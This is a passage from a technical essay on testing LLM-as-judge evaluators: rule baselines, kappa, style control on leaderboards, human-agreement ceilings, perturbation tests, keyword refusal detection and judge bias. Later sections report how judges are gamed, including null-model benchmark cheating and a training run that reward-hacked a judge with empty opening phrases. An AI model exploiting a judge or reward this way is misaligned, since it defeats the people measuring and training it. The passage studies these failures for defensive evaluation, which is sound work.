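The standard error in the example is 1.7 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the gain is 7 ± 3.4 points. With 100 pairs in the same proportions, the interval would be 7 ± 11 points, which is too wide to show whether the LLM judge beats a word count.

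### What kappa adds

Many papers report Cohen's kappa next to raw agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge kept its overall habits but ignored the responses. In pairwise judging with shuffled order, people prefer the first response about half the time, so $p_e$ is 0.5 whatever the judge's habits. Kappa is then 0.50 for the LLM judge in the example and 0.36 for the word count, which is just the raw agreement on another scale.

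Kappa is more informative than raw agreement when one verdict is much more common than the other. If 90% of responses deserve to pass, a grader that always answers "pass" agrees with people 90% of the time, but its kappa is 0. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5 with reasoning agreed with the majority of three experts on 75.3% of overall preferences, with a kappa of 0.44. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on 73.9%, with a kappa of 0.27. These figures imply chance agreement ($p_e$) of 56% for GPT-5 and 64% for Gemini, so more of Gemini's agreement came from favoring the side that the experts usually favored. With only 100 samples, the difference in kappa could still be due to chance.

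Reporting kappa doesn't remove the need to compare a judge with a rule. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected from a judge that ignores the responses, but a word-counting rule depends on the responses, so it still scores 0.36.

### PAJAMA's results by label source

PAJAMA's programs are a stronger baseline than a word count, and Huang and colleagues report the programs' agreement for each data set. The next table compares the programs with the best of the LLM judges tested on the same pairs. The margins are 95% sampling errors, and the gaps are calculated from unrounded figures.

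| Data set | Label source | Pairs | Programs | Best LLM judge | Gap | Best judge's accuracy on the programs' errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | GPT-4 | 5,000 | 81.1% ± 1.1 | 98.0% (Qwen2.5-14B) | 16.8 | at least 89% |
| Prometheus | GPT-4 | 5,000 | 88.8% ± 0.9 | 98.6% (Qwen2.5-14B) | 9.9 | at least 88% |
| PandaLM | people | 894 | 70.4% ± 3.0 | 82.7% (Gemma-4-E4B) | 12.3 | at least 41% |
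| Preference-700K | people and language models | 5,000 | 67.8% ± 1.3 | 73.7% (GPT-4.1) | 5.9 | at least 18% |
| MultiPref | people | 1,700 | 72.2% ± 2.1 | 76.7% (Gemma-3-12B) | 4.4 | at least 16% |

The last column is calculated from the totals. On JudgeLM, the programs are wrong on 18.9% of pairs and the best judge on 2.0%. Even if all the judge's errors fell on pairs that the programs also got wrong, the judge would be right on 89% of the pairs the programs missed (16.8 of 18.9 points). It must therefore be picking up something about GPT-4's labels that the programs miss. On MultiPref, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 16%, so the true figure could be anywhere from 16% to 100%. Huang and colleagues don't report the counts needed to determine it.

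The source of the labels alone doesn't explain the gaps, because PandaLM has human labels and a larger gap than Prometheus. The programs were at a disadvantage on PandaLM for two reasons. First, GPT-3.5 Turbo supplied the labels used to choose the committee and its thresholds, while people labeled the test pairs. Second, all the programs abstained on the same 10.5% of test pairs, the highest share of any data set, and coin flips decided those pairs. Without them, agreement would be about 73%.

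The programs may not judge well on MultiPref, despite the small gap there. If people often disagree about a pair, no judge can match their labels much more than three-quarters of the time, and good and mediocre judges get closer scores. The gap is also uncertain, at about 4.4 ± 2.9 points if the two judges err independently, and picking the best of 22 LLM judges after seeing their scores exaggerates it slightly.

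On the same data set, the programs beat GPT-5 with reasoning, 72.2% to 68.4%. The 3.9-point difference is probably real, since the margin of error is about 3.1 points. But GPT-4.1 scored 75.6% and Gemma-3-4B, a far smaller model, scored 73.7%, which suggests that the difference is due more to GPT-5 doing unusually badly on these pairs than to the programs doing unusually well.

GPT-4.1 leads the programs by 9.6 points overall, but its lead varies by data set. It leads by 12.5 points on the pairs labeled by GPT-4, by 5.5 on the two human-labeled sets together and by 5.9 on Preference-700K. The overall average weights data sets by size, and GPT-4 labeled 10,000 of the 17,594 pairs (57%), so a different mix of data sets would change the overall lead.

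Huang and colleagues defend GPT-4's labels by noting that JudgeLM's labels match human grades more than 90% of the time. If the figure is exactly 90% and applies to pairs, the best judge, which agrees with GPT-4 on 98% of pairs, would agree with people on 88% to 92%. The committee of programs, which agrees with GPT-4 on 81%, would agree with people on 71% to 91%, depending on which pairs each one misses. The programs could therefore be much closer to the best judge than the 17-point gap suggests, or about as far behind.

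Leaving out ties and disputed pairs also affects the gap between judges, because judges presumably do little better than chance on pairs that divide the annotators. If a fifth of all pairs were disputed and every judge scored 50% on them, the 4.4-point gap on MultiPref would shrink to 3.5 points.

Huang and colleagues do not report results for a judge that always picks the longer response, although running one would take a few seconds. They use response length as one way to decide which pairs to pass to an LLM judge, and they test whether padding an answer with filler changes a verdict, but neither experiment measures how often the labels favor the longer response. It is therefore unclear how close a word count alone would come to the programs' 72.2% on MultiPref.

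### How leaderboards subtract what a rule explains

Some leaderboards go beyond reporting a length baseline and try to remove its effect. AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, has an LLM judge compare a model's responses with a reference model's. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues introduced a length-controlled version, which fits a regression to the judge's verdicts and, as Hu and colleagues explain, removes the part related to length. In simplified form, the regression is

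$$P(\text{model wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta + \phi\,\Delta\ell)}},$$

where $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length and $\theta$ and $\phi$ are fitted. Setting $\Delta\ell$ to 0 gives the controlled win rate. With $\theta = 0.1$ and $\phi = 0.3$, a model whose responses are one unit longer wins 60% of comparisons, but its controlled win rate is 52%.

Chatbot Arena adopted the same idea for its vote-based rankings later that year under the name style control. LMSYS (2024), the group that ran the site, controlled for answer length and for the numbers of headings, bold passages and list items. Zilinskas and colleagues give the general form:

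$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta f.$$

Each model has a strength $\beta$, and each feature $f$ has a weight $\gamma_f$ that multiplies the standardized difference $\Delta f$ between the two responses. The leaderboard ranks models by $\beta$ alone, usually on a scale where a 400-point lead means tenfold odds of winning. In the formatting model, one standard deviation more bold text is associated with 19% higher odds of winning, so $\gamma = \ln 1.19 = 0.174$. This equals $400 \times 0.174 / \ln 10 = 30$ rating points, which the adjustment attributes to the bold text rather than the model.

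The site, now called Arena, has since changed the regression. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard went back to the plain Bradley–Terry formula in August 2025 because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it turns into comparisons partway through. It found that voters in these chats favored the model on the left and models from the company whose model wrote the earlier replies, so it added a term for each bias. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended the method to emotional tone. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the ranking code is public, so anyone can refit the regression with other features on the votes Arena releases.

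On the live leaderboard of the French site Compar:IA in July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from rank 47 to rank 1 and Mistral Medium 2508 from rank 2 to rank 28. Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether such changes bring a ranking closer to ability by comparing their own raw and adjusted rankings with seven benchmarks that don't use votes. Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation with all seven, for example from 0.717 to 0.703 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, but none of the differences was statistically clear. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings side by side, which makes sense as long as nobody knows how much of the style effect is bias.

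Hu and colleagues avoid the regression by comparing each response with a reference answer of similar length. They don't have to assume a shape for the length effect, but they need several reference answers per prompt, and the comparison hides any real advantage a model gains from writing longer answers when they are needed.

A team can also test an LLM judge by fitting the regression once to the judge's verdicts and once to people's votes on the same pairs. If the weight on length is 0.6 for the judge and 0.3 for people, the judge overvalues length, even if length is part of quality.

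### Agreement between people as a ceiling

A rule-based baseline gives a floor for an LLM judge's score, and agreement between people is the usual ceiling. Claims that LLM judges have reached this ceiling often rest on an unfair comparison. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) states the common view that well-prompted LLM judges are already "at or above" the level of human agreement in subjective domains.

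Suppose each person picks the better response 80% of the time, independently of the others. Two people then agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of pairs. The majority of three people is right 89.6% of the time, so a judge exactly as good as one person agrees with that majority on

$$0.8 \times 0.896 + 0.2 \times 0.104 = 73.8\%$$

of pairs. Next to the 68%, the judge looks better than people, although it isn't. The 68% isn't a true ceiling either, since a perfect judge would agree with any one person on 80% of pairs.

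*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) makes a fair comparison on three software tasks by holding out each human rater in turn and measuring how well that person agreed with the median of the others. The figures below are Krippendorff's alpha.

| Task and judge | Judge with the median | People with each other | Held-out person with the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a commit message explain why the code changed? (GPT-4) | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
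| Is the code readable? (Mistral Large) | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Is a Python summary adequate? (GPT-4-turbo) | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

In the first two rows, the judge scores below the held-out person, although it seems to beat people without that comparison. The readability gap is not statistically significant. When He and colleagues counted every item, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 also scored significantly below the held-out person on all nine criteria.

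LLM judges can still appear to lead on the items that people disagree about most. GPT-4-turbo appeared to lead by 0.43 on disputed code summaries. He et al. then replaced the judge with a held-out person and used only the other raters to decide which summaries were disputed. That person led by 0.48 on Java and 0.39 on Python, more than GPT-4-turbo did on the same summaries. Selecting items because certain raters disagree on them makes anyone outside that group look better by comparison.

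For a single score, they propose Human-Ceiling Agreement:

$$\text{HCA} = \frac{\sum_i w_i (R_i - D_i)}{\sum_i w_i (R_i - C_i)}, \qquad w_i = \max(0,\, R_i - C_i).$$

For each item, $C_i$ is the average distance between the human ratings, $D_i$ is the average distance between the judge's rating and the human ratings, and $R_i$ is the distance expected if the judge rated at random. The score is 0 for random ratings and 1 when the judge's ratings are as close to the human ratings as the human ratings are to each other. In the paper's example, three people rate each of three items from 1 to 5, and random ratings are spread evenly over the scale.

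| Human ratings | Judge | $C$ | $D$ | $R$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 1, 3, 5 | any | 2.67 | no effect | 1.73 | 0 |

The judge scores (2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1)/(2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67) = 0.60. The formula excludes the last item because people's ratings of it agree less than random ratings would.

A rule's score can replace chance as the zero point for measuring an LLM judge. Suppose a held-out person agrees with the labels on 81% of pairs, the LLM judge on 75% and a word-count rule on 68%. The judge covers 25 of the 31 points between chance (50%) and the person, or 81%, but only 7 of the 13 points between the rule and the person, or 54%.

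Human agreement has to be measured on the same items and the same question as the judge's agreement with people. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five LLM judges and three people rated the same answers on several criteria. For task quality, the correlation between LLM judges and people was 88% as high as the correlation between people, but for two more subjective criteria it was only 58% and 66% as high. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine raters had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other, so noisy labels can explain little of a judge's disagreement with them.

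*MindTailor* (2026), which describes a system for emotional support, instead uses Zheng and colleagues' figures for agreement between people on MT-Bench questions. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable AI behavior, sets a better example by reporting agreement between people on the same kind of cases its LLM judge scored. The judge agreed with people on 86.7% of verdicts, and people agreed with each other on 88.9%. The second figure comes from only 90 comparisons, so its margin of error is more than six percentage points.

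### Which baselines to report

Most of the useful baselines cost almost nothing once a team has labeled pairs.

| Baseline | What a high score would mean |
|---|---|
| Always the same verdict | The labels are lopsided |
| The longer response | Length alone predicts the labels |
| A weighted sum of surface features, tested on pairs not used for fitting | Style predicts the labels |
| Exact checks, where prompts contain checkable requirements | Much of the task needs no LLM judge |
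| Overlap with a reference answer, where one exists | Similarity to a good answer is enough for many pairs |
| A held-out person | The labels are consistent enough to test a judge |

The longer-response rule belongs in every report on pairwise judging because it needs no fitting. A committee of functions like PAJAMA's is a harder test, but a strong result from it is more difficult to interpret because the functions measure many things at once.

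The report should give the four counts of the two-by-two table and the margin of error on the gain for at least the best rule. It should list results separately for each label source, with and without disputed pairs, and state how ties and abstentions were scored. Publishing every judge's verdict on every pair would be even better, because readers could then test the judge against rules its developers hadn't considered.

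## What rules miss, and how each kind of judge can be fooled

Agreement figures are averages over the pairs in a data set, and few of those pairs differ by only one word. A tester can find out what a judge misses by making one small change that ruins a good answer and checking whether the score falls.

### Five ways to ruin an answer

The first row of the table below correctly answers the question "Is Venus hotter than Mercury?" Each of the next five rows changes that answer to make it false, illogical or irrelevant. The last row is another correct answer. The table gives each answer's word count, its score from the judging function in the bread example, and its BLEU score with the first row as the reference.

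| Answer | Words | Judging function | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Venus is hotter than Mercury because its thick air traps heat. Its surface reaches about 465 degrees." | 17 | 6 | 1.00 |
| "Not" inserted after "Venus is" | 18 | 6 | 0.86 |
| The two planets' names swapped | 17 | 6 | 0.79 |
| 465 changed to 265 | 17 | 6 | 0.88 |
| Cause and effect swapped: "Its thick air traps heat because Venus is hotter than Mercury." The second sentence stays. | 17 | 6 | 0.72 |
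| A similar question answered: "Venus is brighter than Mercury because its thick clouds reflect sunlight. They reflect about 75 percent." | 16 | 5 | 0.26 |
| A correct rewording: "Yes. A dense atmosphere keeps Venus at around 465 degrees, which is more than Mercury ever reaches." | 17 | 4 | 0.00 |

The function gives four of the five ruined answers the same score as the original. It takes a point off the fifth, about brightness, only because the word "hotter" is missing. The correct rewording gets the lowest result on both scores because it lacks "hotter" and a reason word, and shares no three-word sequence with the reference.

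In ordinary text, rule-based judges seem to miss rewordings more often than they accept false matches. *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026) used a string matcher and an LLM judge to check whether generated case notes contained the required facts. The two disagreed on 4,779 of 17,722 fact-note pairs. In only 193 of these had the matcher found a string that, according to the LLM judge, either failed to convey the fact or contradicted it. Most of the others were facts that the judge found and the matcher missed. Nobody has compared this judge's decisions on these notes with human ones, so the counts are approximate.

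### Why more features don't solve the problem

Write a surface-feature judge as

$$s = g(\varphi(q, r)),$$

where $\varphi$ lists the features of prompt $q$ and response $r$, and $g$ turns the list into a score. If two responses have the same features, they get the same score, whatever $g$ is. It makes no difference whether $g$ is a weighted sum, a formula fitted to a million votes, or a committee of 80 functions. On such pairs the judge can only abstain or guess. If they make up a share $p$ of a data set, its expected agreement with the labels is at most

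$$(1 - p) + \frac{p}{2} = 1 - \frac{p}{2}.$$

With 20% of such pairs, the ceiling is 90%.

Adding features separates some of these pairs. A function that records which planet's name comes before "hotter" can distinguish the original from the version with swapped names. But this feature gives no basis for scoring one above the other, since both are well-formed and only the facts about the planets make one false. The same is true of 465 and 265. Penalizing the word "not" would catch the second row of the table, but it would also penalize the true sentence "Venus is not colder than Mercury".

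These limits apply to scores computed from the prompt and the response alone, but a program can also use outside information. BLEU separates the two orders of the planets because the reference contains the right one. If two programs differ only in that one has `<` where the other has `<=`, a test on the boundary value will tell them apart. The lookup that Shah and colleagues tested flags exactly the items its record marks as replaced, so two citations worded alike can get opposite verdicts. Outside information can also be wrong. Shah and colleagues added 10% false replacements to some of their records, and a lookup flags false entries as well as true ones.

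An LLM judge gets its outside information from training, which is why it can know that Venus is the hotter planet without a reference.

### Running such tests on judges

Before LLM judges became common, researchers tested automatic scores by making small edits to the text being scored. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) defined 34 types of edit for six text-generation tasks. One type removes common function words, which should lower any score meant to measure fluency. According to *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022), these tests showed that existing scores weren't robust to many simple edits and disagreed with people's ratings.

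Code can make many of these edits. *BabelJudge* (2026) uses functions that cut off the end of a response, shuffle its sentences, alter its numbers, delete names, or pad it by repeating sentences. They rely only on spaces, punctuation, capital letters and digits, so the same code runs on several languages. Padding is a useful test of length bias because it makes the response both longer and worse. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) used a grammar parser to insert negations, swap "and" and "or", and replace a name with another of the same kind from the same document. Its code skips sentences that already contain a negation, since a second one could restore the original meaning.

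A tester also needs edits that should not change the score, because a judge could otherwise pass by marking down every change. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) tests judges with edits that change the correct verdict and edits that change only the layout or wording. *MAWILE* (2026) defines the invariant flip rate as how often a meaning-preserving edit changes the verdict by more than a set tolerance, and the degradation detection rate as how often a harmful edit moves the verdict in the expected direction. A program that gave every response the same score would have an invariant flip rate of zero but detect no harmful edits. In the Venus table, the judging function detects one of five harmful edits and BLEU detects all five, but both fail on the rewording.

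LLM judges also miss edits that make an answer worse. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) cites a 2024 test called FBI, which used 2,400 answers damaged in 22 ways. On average, LLM judges missed the drop in quality more than half the time, though they did better when they had a reference answer. Current models probably catch more than the older ones tested.

A more recent test, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), changed the criterion instead of the response. It reversed the meaning of the rubric for 1,000 medical conversations, so a judge that followed the rubric should have reversed its verdict every time. Gemma's verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases and LLaMA's in 32.2%. Some reversals may have been faulty, because a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote them and the researchers checked them by hand only qualitatively, but both rates are still far below 100%. In code, a developer can reverse a criterion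 by changing a sign, which reverses every verdict except ties.

### Detecting refusals by keyword

Refusals are a practical test of how well a judge can score responses from surface features. Safety researchers need to know how often a model declines requests. Many models decline in stock phrases, so a program can search for "I cannot" or "I'm sorry".

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of the two kinds of judge with *XSTest*, a set of 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?", and 200 unsafe prompts. They labeled the responses by hand as compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, then tried a string match on opening phrases and GPT-4 as an LLM judge. The table counts full and partial refusals together and shows four of the ten combinations of model and prompt set.

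| Model and prompts | People | String match | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, safe prompts | 59.6% | 48.4% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4, safe prompts | 8.4% | 13.2% | 6.4% |
| Llama 2, unsafe prompts | 100% | 98.0% | 85.0% |
| Mistral 7B, unsafe prompts | 36.0% | 7.5% | 27.5% |

The string match was closer than GPT-4 to people's labels for Llama 2, but it was much further off for Mistral 7B. On the safe prompts, both methods ranked the five model versions in the same order as people did. On the unsafe prompts, both got the order slightly wrong near the top, where the versions were almost tied.

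Each method also made errors that the other couldn't make. The string match counted a helpful reply about disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because it began "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster". GPT-4 declined to classify 11 of Mistral's most harmful responses, and Röttger and colleagues counted these as compliance.

Overall rates can look right when false alarms and misses cancel out, so newer studies compare individual responses. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested a list of 31 phrases for detecting refusals against two people's labels for 200 responses from 32 models. The phrase list was right on 77.5%. Of the responses it flagged, 93.0% were refusals, but it found only 53 of the 94 refusals, and the ones it missed were mostly worded indirectly. A language model trained to recognize refusals was right on 90.0% and found 87 of the 94. The refusal rate in this sample would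 be about 29% by the phrase list, 50% by the trained model and 47% by the human labels.

String matching does better on responses to XSTest prompts. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), it agreed with human annotators on 90.0% of responses, and a trained classifier, WildGuard, agreed on 96.3%. Both figures exclude responses on which the annotators disagreed. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends string matching on XSTest because it is reproducible and because an earlier study found it close to human judgment. The paper reports an exception for a base model, one without training to act as an assistant. Base models don't reliably use the stock phrases, and string matching found refusals in 0.4% of this model's responses, while the classifier LlamaGuard-3 found them in 3.2%.

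The accuracy of a phrase list depends largely on the models being tested. Röttger and colleagues noticed that nearly all of GPT-4's full refusals used the same sentence, so a list containing that sentence would catch almost all of them. If the next version words its refusals differently, the measured refusal rate falls even though the model refuses just as often. Someone has to read a sample of responses from each new model to notice the error.

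Some cases need a definition before anyone can count them. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 written rules for six such cases. Under these rules, a request for missing information counts as ambiguous, and a reply that makes cautious remarks but offers no content counts as a refusal. A reply that stays on a harmful topic but leaves out everything usable also counts as a refusal. No phrase list could apply this last rule, because the reply may contain no refusal phrase. LLM judges can do well with clear definitions. The one in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) matched people's final labels on 95 of 100 responses.

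### PAJAMA and five biases

Huang and colleagues argue that programs are less biased than LLM judges, and both PAJAMA papers test this. The 2026 paper uses pairs of equally good answers and either swaps their order or edits one answer by adding rich formatting, false references, gendered wording or filler. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that change. The bias win rate, used only for the four content edits, is how often the edited answer wins. The programs tested were the eight selected for the Prometheus data set.

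| Judge | Flips when the order changes | Flips after content edits | Average flip rate, all five | Bias win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAJAMA | 0% | 15.1% | 12.1% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 44.1% | 6.1% | 13.7% | 28.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.0% | 9.5% | 15.6% | 24.6% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 93.5% | 1.8% | 20.1% | 55.0% |

PAJAMA has the lowest average flip rate of all the judges, but its lead comes entirely from the first column, which covers response order. Its programs score one response at a time, so order can't affect the scores. The same is true of any LLM judge that scores responses one at a time, as some do. On the four content edits, six of the nine LLM judges changed fewer verdicts than the programs did.

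A judge can have a low flip rate because it ignores the content of the answers. A judge that always picked the first answer would reverse every verdict when the order changed but none when the content changed. OLMo-2-13B comes close to this pattern, so its 1.8% flip rate probably comes from giving little weight to the content.

The ideal bias win rate depends on the edit. If a harmless edit is made to one of the two answers at random, an unbiased judge should pick the edited answer about half the time. Filler and false references make an answer worse, so a good judge should pick answers with these edits well below half the time. The programs pick answers with added filler only 16.8% of the time, because many of them penalize very long responses, but they pick answers with false references 47.1% of the time.

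Huang and colleagues made a stronger claim in 2025. They reported that 52 programs kept the same verdict in 64.2% of cases across four biases, compared with 48.4% for Qwen2.5-14B, and that biased answers won 20.3% of the time instead of 44.0%. The three win rates printed for the programs average 15.3%, so one of the figures must be wrong. Without the order test, the programs' consistency drops to 57.3%, still ahead of Qwen2.5-14B at 47.0% but close to Llama-3-8B at 54.7%. On the order test itself, the programs were consistent in 85.9% of cases rather than all of them, probably because they counted a tie as a vote for the second response.

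The two years' results are hard to reconcile. With gendered wording, Qwen2.5-14B changed 57% of its verdicts in the 2025 test and 1% in the 2026 test, although both tests took biased samples from the same collection. The procedure must have changed, perhaps in the judging prompt. The newer test is less favorable to the programs and covers more LLM judges and one more bias.

### Editing the programs

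Huang and colleagues then asked Claude Code, a coding agent, to revise the eight programs. Among other changes, it removed bonuses for numbered lists, bullet points and headings that end in a colon.

| Edit to the answer | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Bias win rate before | Bias win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich formatting | 23.1% | 13.7% | 48.9% | 53.3% |
| False references | 20.3% | 17.3% | 47.1% | 43.2% |
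| Gendered wording | 7.7% | 3.7% | 46.3% | 36.2% |
| Filler | 9.3% | 3.3% | 16.8% | 9.7% |

Seven of the eight figures improved. The average flip rate on content edits fell to 9.5%, the same as Qwen2.5-14B's but still above Gemma-3-12B's 6.1%. The exception was the win rate of richly formatted answers, which rose by 4.4 percentage points after the agent removed the bonuses for formatting. The rate stayed close to one half, so the rise may matter little. But someone reading the edits would probably have expected the rate to fall, so even readable code needs testing after each change.

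The prompt to the coding agent described the four content edits, including the use of markdown, headings, bullet points and emoji. The results therefore show that an agent can repair programs against edits it has been told about. Huang and colleagues would need to test the programs on edits not described to the agent to find out whether they became less biased in general.

### Answers written to win

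Testers made the edits described so far. A developer who wants a high score can also design responses to exploit a judge, and training can produce such responses without anyone intending it.

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) submitted a "null model", a program that gives the same irrelevant text to every prompt, to three benchmarks with LLM judges. The null model reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. AlpacaEval's length control corrects only for length.

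Some rules have a simpler form of this weakness. If a score ignores the prompt, one text can get the highest possible score on every prompt. The function in the bread example does use the prompt, but text that repeats the question's longer words and adds a few numbers and reason words can get the full eight points without saying anything meaningful. Perelman's nonsense essays exploited e-rater in a similar way. Exact checks are harder to cheat because passing them usually means meeting the requirement, and the same text can't pass both a check for exactly 50 words and a check for exactly 80.

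Writing such a text may take no skill. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*) discovered the problem when a training run collapsed. Their model had stopped solving problems and wrote only short phrases that usually introduce a solution, which the LLM judge accepted as correct. They then tested ten such empty responses, including single punctuation marks, on five sets of questions. The judges received the reference answer and only had to check whether the response matched it.

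| Judge | Empty responses accepted, average | Highest rate for one response and question set | Agreement with people on ordinary responses (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | not given |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not given |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

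Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with people on ordinary responses but accepted two-thirds of the empty ones, such as a lone colon. An agreement study couldn't have revealed this, because ordinary responses are almost never empty in this way. Within the Qwen2.5 family, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters combined good agreement with few wrong acceptances, while those with 32 and 72 billion wrongly accepted more.

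Having the judge reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's rate to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question from the judging prompt, so that the judge compared only the response and the reference, worked better on mathematics, cutting Qwen2.5-72B's rate on grade-school problems from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning problems, where a judge often needs the question, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

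Retraining was the most effective fix. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labeled those sentences wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting model, Master-RM-7B (last row), almost never accepted the empty responses and agreed with people as well as GPT-4o did. The training examples didn't include any of the ten test responses.

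A program that extracts a final answer and compares it with the reference won't accept a response that is only a colon, because it finds no answer to extract. Its weakness is that it can reject correct answers. On the benchmark VerifyBench, the rule-based checker math-verify was right about 67.0% of the time and GPT-4o 94.2%. The gap was smaller on a harder version, where math-verify was right 76.0% of the time and GPT-4o 84.3%.

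The judges in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges may reject these particular responses. But research on such attacks has grown, and *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of LLM judges as targets, tools or defenses in security.

### When a correction moves the problem

Once developers know that a judge favors some feature, the obvious remedy is to subtract it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show how this can backfire in training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B to score well on a reward model, minus a penalty for length:

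$$s' = s_{\text{RM}} - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{tokens}}{100}.$$

The penalty is a very simple rule-based judge added to a learned one. It shortened responses as intended, from an average of 204 tokens to 170 as $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 8. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a worse guide to whether its answers were right. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while scores on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Training with $\lambda = 0$ left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the harm. Lamparth and colleagues ran each setting four times.

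Expressing doubt takes words, so a length penalty partly penalizes doubt. Suppose the reward model gives a careful answer of 200 tokens 5 points and a blunt, overconfident one of 100 tokens 4 points. With a penalty of 2 points per 100 tokens, the scores become 1 and 2, and training now favors the blunt answer.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, and they prove that scores on a fixed set of test responses can't rule it out, even if the true quality of every response in the set is known. The reason lies in what training does. In the standard theory, the best-trained model writes response $r$ with probability

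$$\pi'(r \mid q) \propto \pi_0(r \mid q)\, e^{s'(q, r)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before training and $\beta$ sets how far training may move it. The result depends on $\pi_0$, which the test set doesn't contain.

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and every short answer scores one point higher than every long one after the penalty. Before training, model A's answers are 60% long, 30% short and accurate, and 10% short and overconfident. Model B's are 60% long, 10% short and accurate, and 30% short and overconfident. Training multiplies the odds of a short answer against a long one by $e \approx 2.72$. Overconfident answers rise from 10% to 16% for model A and from 30% to 48% for model B, although the judge, the penalty and every score on the test set are the same for both.

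Averages over a test set can also hide bias among responses to the same prompt, which are the ones a judge has to choose between. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published correction for length on five reward models. Across all prompts together, it cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, four of the five models favored shorter answers after the correction, and three of those had a stronger length bias than before it. In one case, using the corrected score to pick the best of several math solutions lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

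A survey of 30 papers that propose or test corrections for judge bias found none with enough evidence to show that a correction had removed a bias rather than shifted it elsewhere. It recommends using the corrected judge to train at least two different starting models, or to select among their responses, and then measuring length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. Most of this is easy to do with code.

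An alternative is to correct several biases at once. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) proposes a way to train reward models that does this, measuring the biases with anything from a word count to an LLM judge. The method improved accuracy on unfamiliar preference data. The objection of Lamparth and colleagues still applies, though, because training can exploit a feature that the method wasn't set up to correct.

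### Who gains from readable code

Huang and colleagues describe bias in a program as "a bug that can be patched". But if the code is published, people could also use it to learn what to put in their responses. Whether being able to patch the program outweighs this risk depends on who or what produces the responses.

If a team scores responses from models that were never trained on its judge, nobody is gaming the score. Readable code is then only an advantage, because the team can find and remove any bonus for bullet points.

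In training, the model learns from the judge's scores without reading its code, so it can find a weakness in an LLM judge as easily as in a program, as Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run shows. Readable code therefore helps the developer but not the model. A developer who suspects cheating can print each part of a program's score during training and see, for example, that the points for numbers have doubled while everything else has stayed flat. No one can trust a similar breakdown from an LLM judge. Simple counts are still easier to exploit than a good LLM judge, so a word count isn't a safe reward even if the developer can watch the model exploit it.

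The critic is mostly right about public leaderboards. Entrants can run published functions on their own computers and revise their responses until the score stops rising, without submitting anything the organizer might notice. Secrecy is only a partial defense, because people can guess that a judge gives higher scores to long, well-formatted answers without seeing its code or prompt. Exact checks can stay public, since passing them usually requires doing what the user asked. For surface-feature scores, an organizer could keep some of the functions private until a round closes and then publish them, so that entrants can check the scoring but can't tune their responses to it in advance.

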